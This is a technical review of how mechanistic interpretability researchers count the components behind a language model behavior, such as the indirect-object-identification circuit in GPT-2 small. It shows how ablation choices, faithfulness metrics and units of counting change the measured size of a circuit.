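# Measuring How Many Components Explain One Behavior of a Language Model

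## The question and the parts of a language model that are counted

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research in which researchers examine a neural network's internal parts, and the numbers that pass between them, to work out how the network computes its outputs. They often choose one narrow behavior of a language model and look for the parts that produce it. The number of those parts is also a useful result, because it bears on how simple the model's method is and whether anyone could ever write a full account of such a model.

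The standard example is a sentence with two names. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification, or IOI. The question is how many parts of the model a correct account of this completion has to mention. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gave a detailed answer for GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that is tiny by present standards. Its account includes 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. That count is now mainly of historical interest, but *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task on GPT-2 small because the right answer is a single word, the sentences vary in controlled ways, and earlier results are available for comparison.

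### From the prompt to the next word

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the picture of what happens next that most later work uses. Every token position has a running vector, the residual stream, with hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer reads the stream, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. No layer overwrites anything. A later layer can remove an earlier contribution only by adding its negative. At the end, the stream at each position is therefore a plain sum:

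final vector = token's starting vector + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers

An attention head moves information from one position to another. It computes a weight for each position up to the current one, and it "attends to" a token if the weight for that token's position is large. Other matrices in the head determine what it copies from that position. The heads in a layer work independently, and the model sums their outputs.

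An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. It typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Each neuron computes a number, its activation, and adds its own fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the stream. The layer's output is therefore also a sum, with one term per neuron.

The model computes its logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, from the final vector at the last position. A higher logit means a higher probability. The usual measure for IOI is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Wang and colleagues found an average difference of 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name.

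Because the final vector is a sum, researchers can measure how much each head adds directly to the logit of "Mary". This can miss parts that matter, because a head in an early layer may add nothing useful to the logits directly and still be essential if a head in a later layer uses its output. Researchers therefore represent the model as a computational graph whose nodes are the heads and MLP layers, with an edge from each node to every later node that takes its output as input. The graph is dense because later nodes take the accumulated sum as input, which connects nearly every early node to nearly every late one.

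A circuit is a subset of this graph proposed as the part that produces one behavior. Definitions differ on whether a circuit must be minimal. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, require only that its parts jointly contribute to the behavior. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, define it as the minimal subgraph that still reproduces the behavior. Without some minimality requirement, a circuit's size means little, because one can always add idle parts to a working circuit.

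The main experimental tool is ablation, which means replacing a component's output with an uninformative value and running the rest of the model as usual. The value may be zero, the component's average output over many prompts, or its output on a changed prompt, such as one where Mary gives the drink and "John" becomes the right answer. To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the logit difference remains.

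### The 26 heads

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards. They ran GPT-2 small on an ordinary IOI sentence and, one head at a time, replaced what the head sends directly to the logits with what it sends when the sentence contains three unrelated names. The logit difference fell sharply for three heads, which attend to "Mary" and copy the name they attend to into the output. Wang and colleagues then looked for the heads that determine where those three attend, and found four that lower the attention to "John". One step further back, they found heads that detect the repetition of "John".

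| Class of heads | Number | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) | 4 | turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Duplicate token, induction and previous token heads | 9 in all | signal that "John" has occurred before, and where |
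| Backup name movers | 8 | copy the name if the name movers are ablated |

With all other heads ablated, these 26 preserve 87 percent of the logit difference.

The circuit contains 18 percent of the model's heads. Wang and colleagues report 1.1 percent because they count each head separately at each token position, and a sentence of sixteen tokens has about 2,300 such pairs. Tigges and colleagues count edges, and note that circuits often contain less than 5 percent of them. All of these figures can be correct, so percentages from different papers are hard to compare without knowing their denominators.

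The figure of 26 also counts only heads. Wang and colleagues left every MLP layer in place during the test. In early trials, the model still did the task well when they ablated any single MLP layer except the first, but it failed when they ablated all the later MLP layers together. A correct account of the behavior must therefore include something in the MLP layers, which the circuit omits.

### A compact algorithm or many narrow rules

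The circuit is appealing because most of it fits a procedure a person could have written: find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. If a model works like this, the list of parts should be short and stay the same when the names, places and objects change.

A compact algorithm also lets researchers predict behavior on untested sentences. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4 percent, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have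 found these examples without the circuit, given enough effort.

Other behaviors need a long list of parts to explain them. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how models such as Llama3-8B complete prompts like "226 – 68 =". They found no general procedure for subtraction, but many neurons that each implement a narrow rule, which they call a "bag of heuristics". One neuron is active when the result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Each rule adds a little to the logit of the right answer, and the sum is usually enough to produce it. The list of parts should grow as the prompts become more varied, because knowing one rule helps little in predicting the next.

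IOI and arithmetic don't divide cleanly into the two cases, because the IOI circuit also has many more parts than its algorithm alone requires. Ten of its 26 heads, the negative and backup name movers, are not part of the three-step procedure. Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative name movers limit the loss from confident mistakes, and that the backups exist because training randomly switched off parts of the network.

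A long list of parts does not prove that a model uses narrow rules, because the researcher may have counted the wrong kind of part. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains the superposition hypothesis that networks represent more features (properties of the input, such as "is written in French") than they have dimensions, by assigning them overlapping directions. One neuron may then take part in several unrelated features, and one feature may be spread over many neurons, so a behavior that uses a few features could appear to use many neurons.

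Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata says he thinks it was the wrong explanation for the evidence that first persuaded the field. He estimates from preliminary audits that most neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, though he also presents this as a working hypothesis. If he is right, neuron counts are more trustworthy than many researchers have assumed.

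Much of the field's original ambition depends on how large these counts are. Elhage and colleagues compared their work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes the hope of listing every feature in a model, which would let researchers say that a network will not perform certain harmful behaviors. Such a list is practical only if it is much shorter than the model. It might be if behaviors share a modest number of parts, but if every behavior has its own set of narrow rules, a complete account could be about as large as the model.

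Two prominent teams have since turned to other work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's group had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems with more direct practical use. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, from seeking full understanding to meeting current safety needs. These decisions about where to direct effort are weak evidence about how long the list would be. Measured circuit sizes are more direct evidence, as long as it is clear what they measure.

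### Carrying the answer, producing it, describing it

The question "How much of the model does this behavior involve?" has at least three meanings, and each gives a different number for the IOI circuit.

Asking how many components explain a behavior can mean asking how many parts carry the answer. The usual tool for this is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from the model's internal vectors. Nikankin and colleagues trained probes at every layer and position of Llama3-8B and could read the result of a calculation with high accuracy only at the final position, from layer 16 onward. But the residual stream keeps whatever a layer adds to it unless a later layer cancels it, so the answer may be readable in a dozen successive layers because only the first of them wrote it. Shi and colleagues therefore place a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of claims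 about a feature. Claims near the top require an intervention and a measured change in behavior.

Looking only for parts that write the answer into the output also misses parts that matter. In IOI, only the three name movers normally raise the output score for "Mary" directly. The S-inhibition heads pass on information about "John", mainly its position in the sentence, and without them the name movers would attend more to "John".

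The question can also mean how many parts are enough to produce the answer, which researchers measure by ablating everything else. By this measure, 26 heads are enough if the MLP layers stay in place and 87 percent of the logit difference is considered sufficient. The 26 include the heads that find the answer as well as those that write it. Not all of them are necessary, however. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent because the backup heads compensated.

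Or it can mean the length of a full description of what the parts do, which can in principle be measured in bits. This length need not be proportional to the number of parts. Four of the eight backup heads closely resemble the three name movers, so one description nearly covers all seven. The arithmetic neurons are harder to describe briefly, because even two neurons with the same kind of rule may need different ranges of numbers written out. For IOI, the three-step procedure is only a summary. It omits how strong each head's effect is and that the S-inhibition heads send two signals, one for which name to avoid and one for its position. A full description would also have to cover what Wang and colleagues say they do not understand, including why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do and what the MLP layers contribute.

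## Fixing the behavior, the replacement values and the score

Before counting the components behind a behavior, researchers must choose the prompts that represent it, the values that replace ablated components, and a score for the output. Each choice can change the count, even if the model and the name of the task stay the same.

### The prompts and their counterfactuals

Most circuit studies generate their prompts from templates, and the mix of templates affects the score. In some IOI sentences the repeated name comes first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave") and in others it comes second ("When Mary and John went to the store, John gave"). Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the 26-head circuit scores consistently higher on the first kind. With more of those sentences in the set, a smaller circuit could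 reach the same target.

Researchers often keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly. In *Explaining the Explainer*, van Breda and Acar (2026) did this when studying a transformer that writes mathematical formulas, so that any failure after ablation had to come from the ablation. The resulting count describes the model only when it succeeds, and can miss components that cause its errors. This filter may exclude many prompts. Llama-3.1 8B answered only 71 percent of IOI prompts correctly in tests by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) for *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem on most of their tasks by using the model's own answer as the target, even when it is wrong.

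The counterfactual prompt determines which part of the behavior the circuit has to explain. A component that computes the same value on both prompts can be replaced without changing the output, so it isn't counted. In the Greater-Than task, a model completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a number above 41. The usual counterfactual changes 1741 to 1701, which makes nearly every ending valid. A circuit for this pair must include whatever distinguishes 41 from 01, but can leave out whatever makes the model output a two-digit number. Likewise, Mueller and colleagues point out that if an IOI counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name.

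### The faithfulness formula

To turn a circuit's score into a share of the model's performance, Mueller and colleagues use a formula that many recent papers share:

faithfulness = (score of circuit − score of empty circuit) / (score of full model − score of empty circuit)

The empty circuit is the model with every component ablated. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 3.5, and 2.1 remains after ablating everything outside the circuit. If the replacement values favor neither name, the empty circuit's logit difference is 0 and faithfulness is 2.1 / 3.5 = 0.60. If they come from a counterfactual prompt with the two names swapped, the empty circuit's logit difference is about -3.5, which means it favors the wrong name. Faithfulness is then (2.1 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 0.80. A researcher who adds components until faithfulness reaches 0.8 would stop in the second case and continue in the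 first. In the second case, a circuit with a logit difference of 0 has a faithfulness of 0.5.

Older results often leave out the empty circuit. For example, the 87 percent that Wang and colleagues reported for IOI is the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's. The empty circuit also has to leave the same components intact as the test does. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) ablates all attention heads and MLP neurons for its empty circuit, but leaves the heads and the first sixteen layers intact when it tests a set of neurons. A circuit with no neurons could therefore score above 0.

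Faithfulness can also exceed 1 when a circuit leaves out components that oppose the measured answer. Suppose the components that support "Mary" add 4.5 to the logit difference and the negative name movers subtract 1.0, so the full model scores 3.5. If an empty circuit scores 0, a circuit with all the supporting components and none of the opposing ones scores 4.5, which gives it a faithfulness of 4.5 / 3.5 = 1.29. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for a circuit in the small model Pythia-70m, on one type of temporarily ambiguous sentence. The full model's faithfulness is 1 by definition, so restoring all the components outside that circuit must lower faithfulness by 2.48.

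Whether such a score counts as a success depends on the aim. *MIB* has two summary measures, both areas computed over many circuit sizes. One improves with any increase in performance, while the other worsens as the score moves away from 1 in either direction. *The Validation Gap* (2025) adds edges twenty at a time until faithfulness is between 99 and 101 percent. A study that looks only for helpful components can stop earlier, with a smaller circuit.

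Cutting scores off at 0 can hide cases where the chosen components produce the wrong answer. *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes a set of neurons in Llama-3.2-1B that scored −0.35 on IOI under zero ablation. The logit difference was −0.57, compared with 1.69 for the full model, so with only these neurons kept, the model gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one.

### Zero, mean and resampled values

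Zero ablation removes everything a component outputs. Mean ablation removes only the part of the output that varies between prompts. Resampling inserts the component's output from another prompt, so it also keeps what the prompts share, but it can bring in evidence for a different answer.

Miller and colleagues show how the choice of replacement value changes a circuit, using a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. At each position, the program outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only the position of each token. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the circuit must include the edge. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling leaves the information intact and the circuit can omit the edge. Neither circuit is wrong, and for IOI, Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include the decision to output a name,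 and mean ablation if it only has to choose which name.

A replacement value can also do damage of its own. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, the loss of information about the prompt, from "spoofing", where the new value gives later components false information or conflicts with their other inputs. To reduce spoofing, they replace each component with the constant that hurts performance least, which they find by training. For the median component of GPT-2 small on IOI, this optimal ablation caused 11 percent of the loss that zero ablation caused, and they attribute the other 89 percent to spoofing.

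Optimal ablation also gives a lower loss for whole circuits. With 1,000 edges kept, the loss was 32 percent lower than with counterfactual values, 62 percent lower than with means and 88 percent lower than with values from random prompts of the same task. If spoofing accounts for much of the loss, many published circuits are larger than they need to be. However, a trained constant can supply anything that all the prompts share, so a small circuit under optimal ablation explains only what differs between the prompts.

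Van Breda and Acar made the most direct recent comparison of sizes, although their transformer is not a language model. They searched for the smallest set of heads and MLP layers that still produces a given mathematical operator.

| Operator and search criterion | Components with mean values | Components with resampled values |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm, accuracy | 50 | 84 |
| Logarithm, logit | 47 | 47 |
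| Sine, accuracy | 57 | 63 |
| Sine, logit | 52 | 62 |

Resampling needed more components in three of the four cases, but the results with the logarithm show that the effect also depends on the score. The search is partly random, so small differences may be due to chance.

For language models, researchers more often keep a circuit fixed and change the replacement values. *CircuitKIT* reports an IOI circuit in Llama-3.2-1B that scores 1.00 with values patched between paired prompts and 0.35 with zeros. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports circuits for completing Python documentation strings that were selected with counterfactual values. Under mean ablation, two of these circuits, one in Gemma-3-1B and one in Llama-3.2-3B, score 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B scores 0.92. The two failing circuits would need more components, or different ones, to pass under mean ablation.

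The choice of replacement values doesn't always matter. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies models that learn from examples in the prompt to add one to every sum. Ablating a few heads made the model return to ordinary addition, whether the replacements were zeros, means or values specific to each prompt. That return is an all-or-nothing result, so it may hide smaller differences between the replacements.

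Comparisons between circuits are less reliable. Geng and colleagues made equal-sized variants of a Greater-Than circuit by swapping some of its components for others, then checked whether the variants with higher faithfulness also gave more right answers on new prompts. The variant with higher faithfulness did worse in 4.4 percent of pairs when faithfulness was measured with resampled values, and in 53.4 percent when it was measured with zeros. The check on new prompts also used resampling, which puts zero ablation at a disadvantage, but a reversal in more than half of the pairs is still hard to dismiss.

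### Token positions and unlisted edges

A head or an edge may be useful at only one token. Researchers can ablate it at the other tokens if the circuit specifies positions, but otherwise they have to keep it at every position. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) reached similar faithfulness on the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small with orders of magnitude fewer edges by selecting edges separately at each position.

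The count also depends on whether a component is counted separately at each position. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly perfect faithfulness with about 200 neurons on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. It counts one neuron at two positions as two components, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower.

Some tests also keep more of the model than the count includes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes source-level evaluation, in which researchers list selected edges but keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge on the list. On a copying task, this raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the listed edges. An edge count from such a test is too low, because the circuit that passed was larger than the one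 reported.

### What each score misses

| Score | What it measures | What a circuit can get wrong unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | right answer's logit minus one wrong answer's | a third word may have the highest logit |
| Probability difference | right answer's probability minus the wrong answer's | large changes in the logits once the right answer is near certain |
| Accuracy | how often the right answer ranks first | how narrowly it wins or loses |
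| KL divergence | distance between the circuit's and the model's probabilities for all tokens | a different top answer, if two were nearly tied |
| Task loss | how improbable the right answer is | how the remaining probability is spread over wrong answers |

If only two names are possible, a logit difference of 3.5 corresponds to a probability difference of 0.94, and a logit difference of 7 corresponds to 0.998. A circuit that doubles the model's logit difference is therefore easy to miss when the score is the probability difference.

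Accuracy and logits can also give sharply different results. When van Breda and Acar used mean values and the logit criterion, their 47-component logarithm circuit kept about three quarters of the model's logit score but never ranked the logarithm first. The full model ranks it first 31 percent of the time. Their 50-component circuit, selected by accuracy, ranked it first 66 percent of the time. That circuit performs the task better than the model, so it describes the model's behavior poorly.

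KL divergence avoids that problem because it is 0 only if the circuit's output matches the model's. Faithfulness then becomes 1 minus the ratio of the circuit's divergence to the empty circuit's, which can't exceed 1. Leaving out opposing components now lowers the score. But a close match over all tokens does not guarantee the same top answer. Geng and colleagues compared equal-sized circuits from four automated search methods on four tasks, with resampled values. In 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the lower KL divergence reproduced the model's behavior less well. They found such reversals with logit and probability differences too.

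Task loss depends on which answer is treated as correct. If that is the true answer, a circuit can have a lower loss than the full model. Li and Janson instead measure loss against the full model's predictions, so any departure from the model counts against the circuit.

### The 2024 test of published circuits

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found no two used the same ablation method. They then retested three published circuits, including the one for IOI, using different methods.

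Wang and colleagues ablated whole heads at specified positions, replacing their outputs with mean values, and got a score of 87 percent. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the median score rose well above 100 percent, although ablating edges matches the circuit's description more closely. Using resampled values instead of means lowered the scores, significantly for heads but not for edges. Ablating at every position also lowered the scores, while computing the means from more prompts raised them.

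The order of averaging also affected the score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89 percent. Computing each prompt's percentage first gives 75 and 200 percent, which average to 138 percent. In the real data, some individual prompts reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues concluded that a set of prompts has no best circuit until someone also specifies the ablation method and the score.

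*MIB* standardized much of this the following year. It gives every prompt a fixed counterfactual, uses the logit difference and the formula above, and tests each method at ten circuit sizes instead of one. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) already calls its counterfactual ablation "standard procedure".

The standard makes results comparable, but it favors circuits found with the same kind of replacement value it uses. With one search method on IOI in GPT-2 small, the average distance from full faithfulness was 0.03 for circuits found with counterfactual values and 0.29 for those found with means. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the first search used the same kind of value as the test. Not everyone has adopted the standard. Arora and colleagues use mean ablation, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) mainly uses zeros, and *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*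 (2025) argues that mean ablation leads to much more complete circuits than patching.

### What a paper must state

A paper's count can be compared with another only if the paper describes the prompts, any filtering by correctness, and the counterfactuals. It must also give the replacement value and the prompts it comes from, and say whether one component at two positions counts once or twice. Finally, it must list every component left in place but not counted, such as the MLP layers in the IOI test.

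The paper must state which score it uses and the order of averaging, and it should report the raw scores of the circuit, the full model and the empty circuit. Readers can use those three scores to convert a simple ratio, such as the 87 percent for IOI, into normalized faithfulness.

Fixing the faithfulness target is just as necessary. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares a standard model with an adversarially trained one on IOI. The two models need the same number of edges at a target of 85 percent, but at 95 percent the standard model needs 16,000 edges and the adversarially trained model needs 2,000.

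## Choosing the unit: heads, neurons, features, edges or weights

A circuit's size also depends on what counts as one part. The IOI circuit has 26 parts if the unit is the attention head, but each of those heads contains almost 200,000 weights. The table uses Llama 3.1 8B, which several of the studies below also use.

| Unit | Number in Llama 3.1 8B | What one unit can hide | Does it count twice at two token positions? |
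|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head | 1,024 | different jobs on different prompts | usually not |
| MLP layer | 32 | 14,336 neurons | usually not |
| Edge between heads and MLP layers | 543,281 or 1,592,881, depending on the convention | a vector of 4,096 numbers | only if the search selects edges by position |
| MLP neuron | 458,752 | two or more unrelated jobs | depends on the study |
| Learned feature | chosen by the researcher, often 32,768 or more per layer | several narrower features | depends on the study |
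| Weight | about 8 billion | little, but one weight rarely means anything alone | no |

### Heads, MLP layers and edges

Heads and MLP layers are the easiest units to search because models have so few of them. The five main models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP layers, but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons.

With so few units, unrelated tasks share many of them. The study covers six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six share 17 components, 14 of them whole MLP layers. Across the models, ablating a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. With circuits made of neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. Counting layers can therefore miss that two tasks depend on different neurons inside the same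 MLP layers.

Neurons also have disadvantages. Neuron circuits vary much more from prompt to prompt. Ablating the neuron circuit for IOI also left accuracy on that task unchanged, probably because attention heads do most of the computation for IOI and a circuit of MLP neurons excludes them.

Edges let researchers keep a head's effect on one later component and ablate its effect on the others. But each edge still carries a whole vector, and the number of edges depends on how researchers count a head's inputs. A head reads the residual stream through three inputs. The query and key together set its attention weights, and the value determines what it copies. GPT-2 small has a total of 156 heads and MLP layers. Its graph, with the token vectors and logits as endpoints, has 11,611 edges if each connected pair counts once, and 32,491 if each head's three inputs count separately.

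### Neurons and the activation basis

"Neuron" has two meanings in this literature. Arora and colleagues use it for one of the activations inside an MLP layer. Mueller and colleagues use it for a single dimension of any hidden vector, including the output of an MLP layer or an attention head. The two are easy to confuse because an MLP layer has both. In Llama 3.1 8B, each MLP layer uses a nonlinear function to compute 14,336 activations, then combines them into an output with 4,096 dimensions.

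Arora and colleagues compared circuits made of activations with circuits made of output dimensions on subject–verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has", and the counterfactual prompt replaces "secretaries" with "secretary". They used four types of sentence, selected the components on 300 pairs of prompts for each type, and tested the circuits on 40 other pairs with mean ablation. Circuits of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output dimensions at similar faithfulness, although the model has 3.5 times as many activations as output dimensions. They found the same pattern in Gemma-2 2B and 9B.

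Their proposed explanation is that the activations form a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture gives each coordinate a special role, because the nonlinear function acts on each number separately. Suppose two neurons receive the inputs 1 and −1, and the function sets negative numbers to zero. The activations are then 1 and 0. If someone rotates the pair of inputs by 45 degrees, applies the function and rotates the result back, the activations are 1 and −1. The choice of axes changes what the layer computes, and this could lead training to align meaningful quantities with single neurons.

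There is no particular reason to expect a single output dimension to mean anything. One could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to compensate, and get a model with exactly the same behavior.

Counting activations gives a different result from counting output dimensions because each neuron writes a vector with 4,096 entries, most of which are not zero. If one neuron alone distinguished plural subjects from singular ones, a circuit of activations would need only that neuron, while a circuit of output dimensions would need a large share of the 4,096 because the signal is spread over nearly all of them. The measured scores fit this explanation, since estimated effects were more uneven for activations than for output dimensions, with more extreme values, so the top few accounted for more of the total.

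These first results used integrated gradients to estimate each component's effect. The nearly perfect faithfulness with about 200 neurons came from another attribution method, RelP. Ablating only those neurons also removed nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. However, the count includes only MLP neurons and leaves out the attention heads, which must carry the information that "secretaries" is plural to the end of the prompt.

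Counting edges instead of nodes greatly changes the measured size of a circuit. Arora and colleagues started from 1,000 neurons and needed about 100,000 edges between them to exceed 80 percent faithfulness. A circuit of neurons keeps every connection between its members, but those connections aren't counted in its size, so the same behavior in the same model can have a size of 200 neurons or about 100,000 edges.

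Arora and colleagues count each token position separately. In a larger circuit of 500 nodes for sentences like the one about the secretaries, neuron 12056 in layer 19 therefore counts three times, at "secretaries", "near" and "cars". *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* adds up a neuron's scores over all positions, so the same neuron would count once. Counting positions separately is useful for describing where the computation happens, while counting each neuron once is useful for describing how much of the model takes part.

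One neuron can also respond to two different things, depending on the sign of its activation. Neuron 12056 responds to plural subjects in English when its activation is negative, and seems to respond to plural forms of the verb for "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese when it is positive. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, explain that this is common in recent models because those models have gated MLP layers. Each activation is the product of two numbers, so it can have either sign, and each sign corresponds to a different direction in the input. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count every neuron as two features, which raises the count for Llama 3.1 8B from 458,752 units to 917,504 without any change to the model.

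Even when its positive and negative activations are treated separately, a neuron may respond to several unrelated things if its weaker activations are included. But its strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as those of learned features.

### Learned features and what they leave out

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. The result is not exact:

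vector = sum of (feature strength × feature direction) + constant + error

The error is the part of the vector that the dictionary does not reconstruct. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured it for public autoencoders on two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M. The autoencoders that allow a fixed number of active features left 6 to 17 percent of the variance unexplained.

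The fixed number of active features also limits the count. The Pythia-70M autoencoders have 32,768 features each, but only 16 can be active at a position. On a prompt of six tokens, each autoencoder can therefore contribute at most 96 nodes to a circuit, however complicated the behavior is. Li found that, in 74 to 89 percent of cases, setting one feature to zero changed which features the next layer's autoencoder selected. A list of features from the intact model may therefore omit features that become active during the ablation test.

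*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) contains the best-known early result on circuit size with learned features. It studied subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, using dictionaries for the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream in every layer. Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. Human raters also found the features easier to interpret than neurons. For several years, these results were a strong argument for counting features.

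Marks and colleagues treated the error vector at each place in the network as one more node that a circuit could include. In Pythia-70M such a vector has 512 dimensions and may contain any information that the dictionary missed. A circuit of 90 features and 10 error vectors would have a reported size of 100, but the 10 errors alone contain 5,120 numbers. The behavior may depend on only a few directions in each error, so the errors may amount to far fewer than 5,120 components, but they could also amount to many more than 10. If a study keeps the errors but doesn't list them as nodes, its count is even further below the true number.

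Marks and colleagues acknowledged that this made the comparison with neurons unfair and repeated the test without the errors. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely damaged the model and limited the faithfulness that any circuit could reach. Removing only the errors in the attention and MLP outputs did less damage. They also measured faithfulness only from the third of the model's six layers onward, so the small circuits explain only the later part of the computation. They left out the first two layers because early features tend to respond to specific words that may not occur in the test prompts.

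The neurons in that comparison were dimensions of output vectors, a basis that Arora and colleagues later found to be very inefficient. This choice probably explains some of the gap between 100 and 1,500, but how much is unknown because they tested Llama and Gemma models, not Pythia-70M.

In Llama 3.1 8B, MLP activations with RelP gave circuits about as small and as faithful as those made of features from autoencoders on the MLP outputs. The comparison followed Marks and colleagues in counting each error vector in the feature circuits as a single node, although each has 4,096 dimensions in this model. This rule favors features, so the tie understates how well neurons did. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* gives some independent support from Gemma-2 2B, where feature circuits were about as specific to their tasks as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent across prompts.

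The two methods may tie partly because they often find the same things. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders. A transcoder is a learned replacement for an MLP layer that predicts the layer's output from its input through a few active features. Many of the features had nearly the same input and output directions as a single neuron. In late layers, these neuron-like features accounted for over half of all feature activations, but the overlap was much smaller in early layers. Feature and neuron counts may therefore agree more closely for behaviors that depend on late layers.

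Features have an advantage for narrow concepts. When Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for units that detect particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded to the right phrase in 75.6 percent of cases, and the best neuron almost never did. Explaining a behavior that depends on such a phrase could therefore take one feature or a combination of many neurons.

The size of the reconstruction error doesn't measure how much of the behavior is missing. Shabalin and Piotrowski also kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained a linear correction for the output. This version matched the original model's next-word probabilities better than the transcoders did, although it reconstructed the layers' outputs much less accurately. Transcoders and autoencoders also make different kinds of error. As *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points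 out, a transcoder approximates what a component computes, while an autoencoder approximates a single vector, so comparisons of circuits have to distinguish the two errors.

### Single weights

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has 12,288 weights, 4,096 in each of three matrices. In an ordinary model almost none of them are zero, so a circuit of 200 neurons can involve over two million weights. Counting weights is more practical in models trained to have few nonzero weights, as in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. For ordinary models, some researchers split the weight matrices into learned pieces called parameter subcomponents. The model uses the same weights at every token position, so each weight is counted only once.

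### Converting between units

Mueller and colleagues needed one measure of size for their benchmark, *MIB*, because it accepts circuits made of different units. They treat a component as equal to all of its outgoing edges. If a circuit keeps only some dimensions of a component's output, each edge counts in proportion:

weighted edge count = sum over the circuit's edges of (dimensions kept in the sending component / all its dimensions)

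Dividing by the number of possible edges gives a percentage.

If we count one edge for each connected pair of components, an IOI name mover head in the tenth of GPT-2 small's twelve layers has 28 outgoing edges. One goes to the MLP in its own layer, 26 go to the 12 heads and one MLP in each of the two layers above, and one goes to the logits.

| What the circuit keeps | Weighted edge count | Share of 11,611 edges |
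|---|---|---|
| The whole head | 28 | 0.24 percent |
| 96 of its 768 output dimensions | 28 × 96/768 = 3.5 | 0.03 percent |
| Only its edge to the logits | 1 | 0.009 percent |
| A whole head in the first layer instead | 145 | 1.25 percent |

In the last row, a head in the first layer counts for five times as much as one in the tenth because more components come after it. Yet it has the same number of weights and isn't necessarily harder to understand.

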